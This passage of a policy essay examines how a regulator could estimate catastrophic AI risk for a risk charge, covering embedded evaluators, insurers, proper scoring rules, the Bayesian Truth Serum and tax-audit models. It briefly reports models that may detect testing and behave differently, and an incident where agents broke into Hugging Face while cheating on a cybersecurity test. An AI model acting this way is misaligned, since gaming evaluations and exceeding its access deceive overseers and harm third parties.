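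The researchers introduced all the changes to the audits together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment are the easiest parts to copy. A government could levy a fee on all frontier developers, use it to pay evaluators, and assign them to companies at random. However, only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so there would be few to choose from. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works, so frequent changes would be wasteful. Gujarat's ordinary rules let an audit firm serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a similar limit might suit AI.

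Repeating a measurement would help check some parts of an AI risk estimate. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 40 of 100 test tasks in virology, and another team runs the same test and gets 65, the evaluator probably made a mistake or was too lenient, and the government could cut its pay. But if the evaluator puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the other team puts it at 1 in 1,000, nobody can tell which is nearer the truth. Evaluators whose pay depended on matching the other team would try to guess its answer. Plosser and Santos raise the same concern about banks, comparing it to Keynes's newspaper beauty contest, in which whoever picks the most popular faces wins.

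The government should therefore separate measuring a model from converting the measurements into a probability. Evaluators would report test scores, and a standing panel would publish one method, applied to every developer, for converting scores into expected harm. SaferAI's cyber method already allows this separation. The remaining judgement would be public and in one place, so developers and their critics could both challenge it.

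A boiler's owner can tell when an auditor is measuring it, but an AI model may itself be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists this among the limits of testing only finished models. If a model did this, a second team that repeated the test would get the same misleading result.

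### Who assesses frontier models now

Developers mostly assess their own risk. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and the leading companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's test results and safeguards. SB 53 and the EU AI Act require developers to assess risk but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, leave the method largely undefined. The EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling and estimation but doesn't define the phrase, and experts disagree on what it means.

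New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also puts safety duties on large developers, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These laws make developers produce evidence that could help set a charge. But calculating the charge base requires a probability to multiply by a loss, and a developer can instead describe its risk in words such as "low".

The companies began to let outsiders see more in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Their models had recently caused real incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier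 in development. Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed a voluntary White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

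On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

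OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz feared that the company was backing away from the stronger pledge.

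These arrangements give evaluators much better information than they had a year ago, and information was the main thing outsiders lacked. They don't yet include the changes Duflo and colleagues made in Gujarat. Each company still chooses its evaluators and decides what they may see, and no public body repeats their measurements. There are also few people to do the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that METR's six-person team can't audit a frontier laboratory and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The European Central Bank's review of banks' internal risk models, which began in 2017, involved around 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations.

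An evaluator could still help set a charge by checking individual inputs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Suppose a developer declares a low risk partly because it says its monitors cover every internal use of the model. If an evaluator found that they covered only half, the regulator could recalculate the charge with the corrected figure. METR's work with both companies might also help regulators compare them, if its agreements permit that.

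### Insurers or licensed verifiers

Some scholars and legislators want the government to license private organisations to assess AI developers. In one version, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets, the government sets the safety outcomes and developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Supporters argue that private regulators would understand the technology better than legislators do and that competition would keep their standards up to date.

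Several legislatures have already considered the idea. A Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot scheme. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives since July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A version of California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from liability for harm.

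The law professor Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers. A strict verifier would lose customers, so competition would favour leniency. Issuers of securities similarly shopped among credit-rating agencies for the best rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil thinks that protection from liability would worsen the problem, because a developer would then do only what earned it the certificate.

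He would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer verify the risk. The insurer has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, because it would lose money on claims if its estimate were too low and lose the customer if it were too high. It can also monitor the developer throughout the policy and require changes as a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge whether a particular model is safe.

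According to Weil, supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. He answers that spotting leniency would take the same expertise the government was trying to do without. Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private company that has certified the safety of electrical products for more than a century, even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil points out that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and that it built its authority while answering to them. He thinks manufacturers' payments do little harm today because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might injure, so they want strict tests. An AI cyberattack, by contrast, could hurt a company that never used the model.

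Weil is right that developers should not choose their own verifiers, but insurance isn't the only remedy. In Gujarat, the same auditors became much more accurate when someone other than the firms they audited assigned and paid them. Legislators could add those rules to a licensing scheme. The regulator would also need to check the verifiers, and Weil's doubt about its expertise is partly justified here. Gujarat's regulator needed only an outside agency that could measure smoke and waste water. An AI regulator could hire a second team to repeat the capability tests, but it would need its own experts to judge the rest of the verifiers' work.

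Weil's own solution works best for losses that an insurer can pay. He concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme and very improbable catastrophes, because the insurer would go bankrupt and so has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For example, an insurer with $50 billion of capital might cover the invented model, which has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The insurer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million a year, while the expected harm is $100 million. A premium based on that expected loss would cover a twentieth of the expected harm.

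Insurers would also face the problem of the over-optimistic bank. Suppose three insurers honestly estimate the invented model's risk at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The developer will buy from the most optimistic one, because its premium is the lowest. An insurer that underestimated the risk of car accidents would soon learn this from its claims, but one that underestimated the risk of a catastrophe could collect premiums for decades without finding out.

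Weil therefore wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover. Disclosure would help a regulator set a charge. Liability would be harder to enforce, because nobody can easily prove that an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is false if no disaster has happened. Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting the model from theft, reduce catastrophic risk as well. That is plausible for theft and for models that break out of test environments, but it doesn't give the regulator a figure on which to base a charge.

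The work of estimating catastrophic risk for a charge is probably best divided. A public agency would assign and pay the evaluators, and an expert panel would convert their measurements into expected harm. Developers would have to supply information but would not choose the method. Insurers would cover the smaller losses, and their premiums would help check the panel's estimates. If the panel put the expected harm from incidents costing $1–10 billion at $5 million a year, and every insurer wanted $60 million to cover them, the insurers' costs and profit would be unlikely to explain the whole gap. The agency would then have reason to re-examine the panel's method, including how it estimates larger disasters.

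## Payment rules meant to make honest reporting pay

Even with publicly assigned evaluators and an expert panel, a regulator will need some information that only the companies have. It can get this information through audits, or by paying people under rules that make them expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Some of these rules base payment on how a report compares with what later happens, and others on how it compares with other people's reports.

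### Scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave and whether the event happened. The rule is "proper" if forecasters expect the best score when they give the probability they believe. The two best-known proper rules, for a reported probability q, are:

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | ln(q) | ln(1 − q) |
| Quadratic score | −(1 − q)² | −q² |

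The best possible score is zero, and all others are negative. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%. The scores they should expect from three possible reports are:

| Report | Expected logarithmic score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.765 | −0.25 |
| 30% | −0.611 | −0.21 |
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.25 |

Under both rules, a forecaster with any belief p does best on average by reporting p. The expected logarithmic score for a report of q is p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q equals p, where the score is highest. Under the quadratic rule, reporting q instead of p lowers the expected payment by (p − q)². Reporting 10% instead of 30% therefore lowers it by 0.2², or 0.04, as in the table.

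In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer the logarithmic rule for tiny probabilities. Under that rule, a forecaster who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens. The quadratic rule's worst score is finite, so the forecaster can recover from it.

### Why scoring the developer fails

Suppose the developer of the invented model knows that its yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 but declares 1 in 100,000. Its charge falls from $100 million to $10 million, a saving of $90 million. The government could also score the declaration and make the developer pay a stake of S dollars for every point below zero. With p as the true risk and q as the declared one, the logarithmic rule makes the lie cost, on average,

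S × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first term is 1/10,000 × ln(10), or 0.000230, and the second is about −0.000090, so the lie costs 0.000140 × S. For that to equal $90 million, S must be about $640 billion.

Even at that stake, the developer does better by telling a smaller lie, because a lower figure still reduces the charge. The report that minimises the developer's total cost is very nearly p × S / (S + $1 trillion), or 0.39 of the true risk. Declaring about 1 in 26,000 saves the developer $61 million on the charge, against an expected loss of only $21 million on the score. Getting the declaration to within 10% of the truth would take a stake of $9 trillion.

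The quadratic rule needs a far larger stake because it gives nearly the same score to different small probabilities. The lie costs S × (0.0001 − 0.00001)², or 0.0000000081 × S, so S must be about $11 quadrillion, roughly a hundred times the world's yearly economic output. Karger and colleagues use a version of the rule that doubles every score, which would halve the stake to $5.6 quadrillion. In both cases, the developer still does best by reporting only 0.55 of the true risk.

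Nearly all of the penalty also comes due only if the catastrophe happens. With a $640 billion stake, an honest developer would pay $64 million on its score in a year without a catastrophe, and a dishonest one would pay $6.4 million. Including what it saves on the charge, the dishonest developer comes out $148 million ahead in 9,999 years out of 10,000. In the remaining year, lying costs it an extra $1.5 trillion, which no developer could pay. Scoring therefore has the same judgment-proof problem as liability. A developer worth $100 billion can expect to lose at most $10 million a year by lying, while saving $90 million on the charge.

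### Scoring outside experts

Much smaller payments could be enough to get honest reports from outside experts, because they do not owe the charge, but the score still cannot show who was right until the catastrophe happens. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, points out that experts will not care much about a reward due after a global catastrophe. If they care only about what they are paid when no catastrophe happens, they do best by reporting zero risk, whatever they believe.

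If experts knew that a regulator would judge their forecasts only after a disaster, they would give high estimates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that scoring forecasts only when an extreme event has occurred tends to discredit skilful forecasters. For example, after a catastrophe with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, an expert who had given it 50% would look better than one who had given the correct figure.

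Karger and colleagues would collect unbiased forecasts of catastrophic risk and let policymakers add caution afterwards. They oppose scoring rules that punish underestimates more than overestimates, which some people want because underestimates are more dangerous. Adding caution afterwards is also better for a charge, because a court could then see how much of the charge came from the estimate and how much from the government's caution.

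Proper scoring remains the best tool for questions whose answers can become known. Lehmann adds that it works even when the chance of learning the answer is small, because scaling down all the expected payments equally doesn't change which report is best. A regulator could pay its panel to forecast the results of a planned trial, such as how many novices will complete a hacking challenge with a new model's help. The panel's accuracy would be evidence about part of its risk estimate, but would not test its guess about how many people want to attack.

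### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 the MIT researcher Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. His Bayesian Truth Serum asks each respondent for their own answer to a multiple-choice question and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. A respondent who chooses answer k scores

ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j),

where x_j is the share of respondents who choose answer j, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and p_j is this respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first part, the information score, is high for an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part is a penalty for inaccurate predictions, and α sets its weight. If α is 1, all the scores add up to zero.

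Suppose a regulator asks ten experts whether the invented model's yearly risk is above 1 in 10,000. Four say yes, and each predicts that 30% of the group will say yes. Six say no, and each predicts that 15% will say yes. The geometric means of the predictions are 19.8% for yes and 78.6% for no.

| | Experts who say yes | Experts who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | ln(0.4/0.198) = 0.70 | ln(0.6/0.787) = −0.27 |
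| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Total, with α = 1 | 0.68 | −0.45 |

If one of the four had said no while keeping the same prediction, that expert's total would have dropped from 0.68 to −0.12. The six could have earned more by saying yes, but they had no reason to expect this. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who believes the risk is high will therefore expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expect it to score well. If everyone reasons this way, each respondent expects to do best by being honest, provided the others are honest too.

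These assumptions are demanding. Respondents must start from the same prior beliefs and differ only because each has seen a different piece of evidence. Lehmann thinks this is realistic for people labelling data or describing their own behaviour, but not for more complex judgements. Respondents must also choose from a fixed list, so the regulator would have to ask about ranges of risk instead of exact figures.

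Scores can be odd when experts choose among ranges. In a survey of long-term energy prices that Lehmann reviews, experts who forecast that the price of oil in Australia would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, would have scored well, but those who forecast 26–50% would have had a negative score. Similarly, a panel estimating catastrophic risk might earn more for answering 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 than for answering 1 in 10,000.

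Experiments with the Truth Serum have had encouraging results, but most of them did not test the formula. The researchers told respondents that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining why, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. In one study by Weaver and Prelec, people making real donations gave 44% of their earnings. People asked hypothetically said they would give 77%, but those who were also assured that honesty would earn them the most said 47%. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave no such assurance and only showed respondents their scores after each question. Respondents gradually stopped claiming to recognise invented names, which is some evidence for the formula itself.

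The assurance that honesty pays best can also be false, because it holds only if the other respondents are honest and share the same prior beliefs. That may not matter in a survey about donations, but an AI developer with $90 million at stake would have its own staff check the formula.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, needs only one answer from each person. The organiser turns that answer into a probability that another respondent will give the same answer, and pays the person according to a proper scoring rule.

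Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous. An evaluator's tests raise a warning for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Two evaluators test the same model separately. If one sees a warning, there is a 57% chance that the other does too; if not, the chance is 14%. The regulator pays each evaluator $1,000 × [1 − (outcome − probability)²]. The outcome is 1 if the other evaluator reports a warning and 0 if not. The probability is 57% if the evaluator being paid reports a warning and 14% if not.

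If the other evaluator is honest, an evaluator who sees a warning expects $754 for reporting it and $570 for hiding it. Over many models, two honest evaluators would average $851 each. But if they agree never to report a warning, each gets $981 every time, so they earn the most by hiding warnings, which is also what developers would like best.

Gao and colleagues tested a simple form of peer prediction in 2014. Online respondents paid this way quickly settled on false reports that earned them more, while those who received a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann warns that the game made cheating easy, because respondents played many rounds and saw every possible payment. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. Judging a frontier model takes a lot of work, so some reward for accuracy might help. However, the few organisations able to evaluate such models would meet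 repeatedly, as these respondents did.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into groups at random and asks each group to predict another group's median estimate. No group knows what the others will say, so in theory its best strategy is to work out the right answer and assume the others will do the same. Karger and colleagues stress that forecasters would learn their scores within days instead of decades. They propose using the method for judgements nobody can check, such as which policies would reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic.

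Karger and other researchers tested reciprocal scoring in 2021 with 1,284 people on ten forecasting tasks. It produced significantly more accurate answers than simply asking, and nearly matched proper scoring against the real outcomes. But participants predicted the answers of separately recruited superforecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves, rather than those of an equal group. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how far various policies would reduce COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly close, but nobody could check whether they were right.

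Atanasov and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Lehmann summarises, scored people against a combination of other people's estimates. This improved their judgements of low-probability events about as much as scoring them against the outcomes did.

These methods give experts little reason to reveal what only they know. Lehmann illustrates the problem with players who earn points when they give the same label to a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, a panel member who has heard about a serious unreported incident at a developer would have to ignore it to score well, since the other group's median won't reflect it. A group's median may contain more information than one player's guess, but a secret that one person knows will rarely change it. Reciprocal scoring is therefore more useful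 for making a panel work carefully with shared evidence than for discovering what developers are hiding.

### Trout's insurance programme

The most detailed proposal to use such a method for AI is the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, designed to provide compulsory government cover for disasters too large for private insurers. It would work as follows:

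- Every developer that trains a model above a set amount of effective computing power, which is the computation used adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would pay a fee for each training run.
- A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do.
- A regular survey, perhaps yearly, would estimate their probabilities. A typical question would be how likely disaster D is within time t for an AI trained with computing power x.
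- Outside experts and the developers themselves would answer, and the Bayesian Truth Serum would set their rewards.
- Nobody could train a new frontier model without having taken part in the last survey.
- The regulator could leave out a developer's own answer when it calculated that developer's fee.
- Respondents who colluded would face heavy fines, and whistleblowers would get modest rewards. Respondents could not survey experts themselves just before the official survey.

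Trout would use the revenue for safety research, adding public money to what developers give. The top-up would grow with the number of contributors, so a project that several developers support would get more than a project that only one supports. The proposal's main attraction is that the survey would let developers reveal what their private information implies about the risk without disclosing the information itself.

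A fee for each training run does less to encourage care than it could. If the survey question used to set the fee mentions only computing power, a careful developer and a careless one are charged the same, so the question would have to cover safeguards too. Trout makes a similar criticism of the American nuclear indemnity fee, which depended on a reactor's power output. A single fee at training also wouldn't rise if the developer later removed a safeguard.

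### Leaving out a developer's own answer

Developers are most tempted to understate the risk when their answers affect their own fees. Trout suggests either offering a very large survey reward or leaving the developer's answer out. In the survey of ten experts, switching to the dishonest answer lowered a respondent's score by 0.80 points. If a developer expected a similar result, and its answer alone would decide whether it saved $90 million, the reward would have to be about $113 million per point. An outside expert paid on the same scale who gave the less successful answer would owe $51 million, so the regulator would need a much smaller scale for outsiders.

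A cheaper rule is to leave each developer's own answer out of the estimate used to set its fee. Developers could still collude to lower one another's fees, but this has little effect when there are many outside experts. Suppose 95 outside experts and five developers respond, and the regulator uses the arithmetic mean. If the developers secretly agree to answer 1 in 100,000 and everyone else answers 1 in 10,000, each developer's fee falls by only $3.6 million, from $100 million. With ten outside experts, it would fall by $26 million.

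But this arrangement gives developers a reason to overstate the risk. In the larger survey, suppose the highest answer available is 1 in 100. A developer that chooses it adds (0.01 − 0.0001)/99, or 0.0001, to the mean that sets each rival's fee. This doubles each rival's bill to $200 million and leaves the developer's own unchanged. Trout relies on the same effect to keep developers from agreeing to understate the risk, since a developer that breaks ranks raises its competitors' fees. The Truth Serum should penalise an exaggerated answer, but to deter exaggeration, the penalty would have to exceed what the developer gains from its rivals' higher fees.

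Using the median would limit the damage but ignore a worried minority. Alternatively, the regulator could leave developers' answers out of every fee and use them only to choose what to investigate. That would be safer, but it would give up much of the private information the survey was meant to collect.

### Collusion, shared error and small panels

Lehmann concludes that no mechanism of this kind fully prevents collusion, because the rewards depend only on what respondents say. Fines would discourage developers from emailing each other about their answers, but five companies could still each publish a risk report that put the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 and then repeat that figure in the survey. This would have the same effect as collusion without any agreement, and the reports might be sincere.

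The ban on private surveys shows another difficulty. The Truth Serum works only if people predict others' answers from their own evidence, and the Forecasting Research Institute already publishes surveys of AI experts. Suppose all ten experts in the example had read that 40% of specialists would say yes. They would all predict 40%, and if four did say yes, everyone's score would be zero whichever answer they gave, so the regulator would in effect be paying a flat fee. The regulator could ask about new models before anyone else did, but it could not stop experts from reading one another's work.

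A shared error is harder to deal with, because all these methods reward agreement in some form. If every expert misses a hidden flaw in a model, they could all say the risk is below 1 in 10,000, predict that everyone will agree, and get the same score as if they had been right. The Truth Serum can sometimes favour an informed minority over an uninformed majority, but only if somebody is informed. Paying the experts more would make them look harder, which might help one of them find the flaw.

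The original Truth Serum also works poorly with small panels, because it compares predictions with actual frequencies and so needs many respondents. Lehmann gives the example of a reviewer who expects 1 in 16 colleagues to recommend a paper. Nobody can check that prediction properly with fewer than 16 responses. In the ten-expert survey, each answer makes up a tenth of the share used to score it. If one expert switched from no to yes, the share saying yes would rise from 40% to 50%, which alone would add 0.22 to the information score.

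*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the method to training language models, using groups of 64. It notes that Prelec also gave a formula for smaller groups, which leaves out the answers of the two people being compared. It also cites a proof by Witkowski and Parkes that the Truth Serum can fail to reward honesty when there are three respondents. A prediction of 0% or 100% can produce an infinite loss, so the organiser has to set limits.

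Later researchers have designed versions that work with two or three people, but these are usually more complicated. There may be fewer experts than the formulas require. In GovAI's second survey on computer worms, only four of the respondents were cybersecurity experts. If those four had trained together and read the same papers, they would provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

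Trout acknowledges that the Truth Serum needs more tests, but thinks the existing studies are consistent with the theory. Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using any of these mechanisms in policy, because the evidence is sparse and weak. He would compare them with the usual practice of simply asking people, which mostly works well. So a sensible default for independent experts with no stake in the charge is to ask them and examine their reasons. Reciprocal scoring is the most promising addition, and a regulator could try it on half of its panel.

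### Using rivals' knowledge

AI companies may understand each other's risks better than the government does, since they use similar methods and hire one another's staff. Friedman's shared residual liability would divide unpaid damages among the companies according to how risky each one is, which would give them a financial reason to challenge a rival's low risk estimate.

Suppose five developers, each worth $100 billion, each have a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a $300 billion disaster. If developer B causes one, B pays $100 billion and the other four owe $50 billion each. But if A has understated its risk tenfold, A owes only $6.5 billion and the other three owe $64.5 billion each. C would therefore owe an extra $14.5 billion if B, D or E caused a disaster. The chance of that is about 3 in 10,000 a year, so exposing A is worth about $4.4 million a year to C.

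That would pay for some investigation, but it is small compared with the $90 million that A could save on a charge. As with scoring rules, the payment depends on a rare disaster. Rivals also can't see inside one another's companies, and a developer that exposed A might draw scrutiny to its own figure.

Shared liability could also make collusion easier. Friedman wants competitors to agree on safety practices and audits, and suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to make clear that this is legal. Such cooperation would be useful for safety, but the same companies would be answering Trout's survey, and could be fined for discussing their risk estimates with each other. A government that adopted both ideas would have to let companies share safety methods but forbid them to discuss the estimates they planned to declare.

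Companies could also form a mutual insurer to cover one another's liabilities, as many large American law firms have done. Friedman suggests basic cover for members that meet minimum safety standards and more for those that adopt further practices, with higher contributions from riskier members. A regulator could use these contributions as evidence. If the mutual charged company A three times as much as company B while both declared the same risk, the regulator would have reason to examine A's declaration first.

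### Menus of contracts

A regulator could also learn about a company from the terms it chooses. Car insurers often charge less to drivers who agree to pay more of the cost of an accident themselves. Careful drivers have more reason to accept, so the choice is some evidence of how carefully a person drives.

Suppose a regulator knows that a model's yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, but not which. The correct charges are $10 million and $100 million. The developer is worth $100 billion and can choose between two contracts:

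| | Fee | Liability after a disaster | Total expected cost to a safe developer | Total expected cost to a risky developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | $9 million | $100 billion | $10 million | $19 million |
| Contract 2 | $18 million | None | $18 million | $18 million |

The safe developer chooses contract 1 and the risky one chooses contract 2, so their choices reveal their types. But the risky developer pays less than a fifth of the correct charge, because if the fee in contract 2 went above $19 million, it would choose contract 1 and pretend to be safe. The regulator could raise both fees, but to collect almost $100 million from the risky developer, it would have to charge the safe one about $91 million, nine times the correct amount.

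Under the menu, the two developers' payments can't differ by more than about $9 million, because that is the difference between their expected losses when each can lose at most $100 billion. The regulator also can't use what it has learned to raise the risky developer's charge the following year, because a developer that expected the increase would choose contract 1 from the start.

A menu would work better if the contracts differed in a term that was costly for a risky developer even without a disaster. For example, a company could pay a lower fee if it gave inspectors permanent access to its systems. A safe developer would have little to fear from the inspectors, while a risky one would expect them to find problems and raise its charge.

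## Audit rates and penalties for understated risk

Like a regulator that relies on AI developers for information, tax authorities depend on what taxpayers report, so they check some declarations and punish false ones. Economists usually analyse this with a 1972 model by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo, which treats a taxpayer as an investor. Hiding income is like buying a risky asset instead of a safe one, because the taxpayer gives up a certain tax bill for a gain if the income goes unnoticed and a loss if an auditor finds it.

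### The tax evasion model

In the model, a taxpayer has a true income W, which the tax authority does not know, and declares an income X. The tax rate is t. With probability p, the authority detects the hidden income, W − X, and charges a higher rate, s, on it. The taxpayer keeps W − tX if undetected and W − tX − s(W − X) if detected. Hiding one more dollar saves t for certain and costs s with probability p, so it raises the taxpayer's average after-tax income whenever p × s is less than t.

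Penalties are often a multiple of the tax evaded, on top of the tax itself. If that multiple is m, then s = t(1 + m), and honesty pays when

m > (1 − p)/p.

To deter evasion, the penalty must exceed the sum evaded if the chance of detection is 50%, nine times that sum if the chance is 10%, and 99 times if it is 1%. These thresholds assume a risk-neutral payer, who cares only about the average result. A payer who dislikes risk will hide less, but will start hiding once the penalty falls below the same threshold, because hiding the first dollar involves almost no risk.

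Under a risk charge, the developer declares expected harm instead of income. Suppose again that the developer of the invented model knows its yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 but declares 1 in 100,000, which saves it $90 million. If p is 10%, the penalty must exceed 9 × $90 million, or $810 million. That is far less than the $640 billion stake that a logarithmic scoring rule would need, because an audit can expose the lie without a catastrophe.

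An audit may fail to prove a misstatement that exists. If the regulator audits 10% of declarations and proves only 30% of the misstatements it audits, the chance p that a misstatement is audited and proved falls to 3%, and the penalty must exceed about $2.9 billion.

| Share of declarations audited | Chance that an audit proves the lie | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
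| 10% | 100% | 10% | $810 million |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | $2.9 billion |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | $210 million |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | $1.7 billion |

A tax authority can't audit all of its millions of taxpayers, but there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could audit each of them every year. In the example, annual audits would cut the necessary penalty from $2.9 billion to $210 million. The most important factor would then be the chance that an audit could prove a developer had understated its risk.

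Auditors can also accuse honest developers by mistake. Suppose they wrongly find a misstatement in 1% of honest declarations. Lying then raises the chance of a penalty from 1% to 3%, rather than from 0% to 3%, so the penalty needed to deter it rises from $2.9 billion to $4.4 billion. An honest developer would expect to lose $44 million a year to mistaken penalties, almost half of its correct charge. With yearly audits and a 30% chance of proving a misstatement, the penalty would be about $217 million and the honest developer's expected loss about $2 million.

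### How large a penalty can be

A developer worth $100 billion could pay the $2.9 billion penalty in the original example, but a start-up worth $1 billion could not. Suppose instead that the large developer's model has a true yearly risk of 1 in 100 and the developer declares 1 in 10,000. It would evade $9.9 billion in charges a year, and with a 3% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $320 billion to deter it. The penalty needed for deterrence grows with the risk, but the developer's wealth may not, so fines work worst for the most dangerous models. Yearly audits with a 30% chance of proving the understatement would cut the required penalty to about $23 billion, which the large developer could pay.

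Courts also limit penalties. In 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare at an airport, because the loss would have been grossly disproportionate to the offence. In 2003 it indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. That case concerned a jury's award, and courts give legislatures more freedom. Even so, a regulator asking for 32 times the sum evaded should expect the same objection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids disproportionate criminal penalties.

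Letting the regulator reopen earlier years could shrink the multiple. If a developer lies for ten years, with a separate 3% chance of detection each year, the chance of being caught at least once is about 26%. The regulator could then collect ten years of unpaid charges, and the penalty on top would need to be only about 2.8 times the total evaded. That is still about $2.5 billion, but a court can more easily accept a fine of three times the sum than one of 32 times. The regulator would have to prove the lie years later, so developers would have to keep their test logs for at least that long.

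The threat of prison deters lying even when a company can't pay a fine. American law makes chief executives of listed companies certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. A similar rule for risk declarations would expose signers to prison even though they have no share in what the company saves by lying. But prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the signer knew the declaration was false, which would be possible for a forged test log and very hard for an optimistic probability.

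### Why most people pay their taxes anyway

American tax penalties are much lower than the model requires. The usual penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax for carelessness and 75% for civil fraud. With a 75% penalty, honest reporting costs less on average than fraud only when the chance of detection is above 57%, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits fewer than 1% of individual returns a year. Even so, the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) estimates that Americans paid 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time.

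Part of the explanation is that the IRS often knows the answer before the taxpayer files. Employers report wages and withhold tax from them, and banks report interest. The share of income that taxpayers misreport depends heavily on these arrangements:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Third parties report it and withhold tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Third parties report it but do not withhold | 6% |
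| Little or no third-party reporting, as with many small businesses | 55% |

Individuals were projected to underreport $381 billion in income tax for 2022, according to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal policy group. Income with little or no third-party reporting accounts for $179 billion of that, including $117 billion from sole proprietors outside farming.

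The misreporting rates rest on audits of returns for 2014–2016, and the IRS assumed that behaviour had not changed since. Newer estimates were due in autumn 2025, but Barry Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency has delayed them. People who run their own businesses may also differ from employees in other ways, such as how carefully they keep accounts, so reporting may not explain the whole difference between 1% and 55%.

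*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) gives stronger evidence from an experiment with more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, the officials sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties but substantial evasion on self-reported income.

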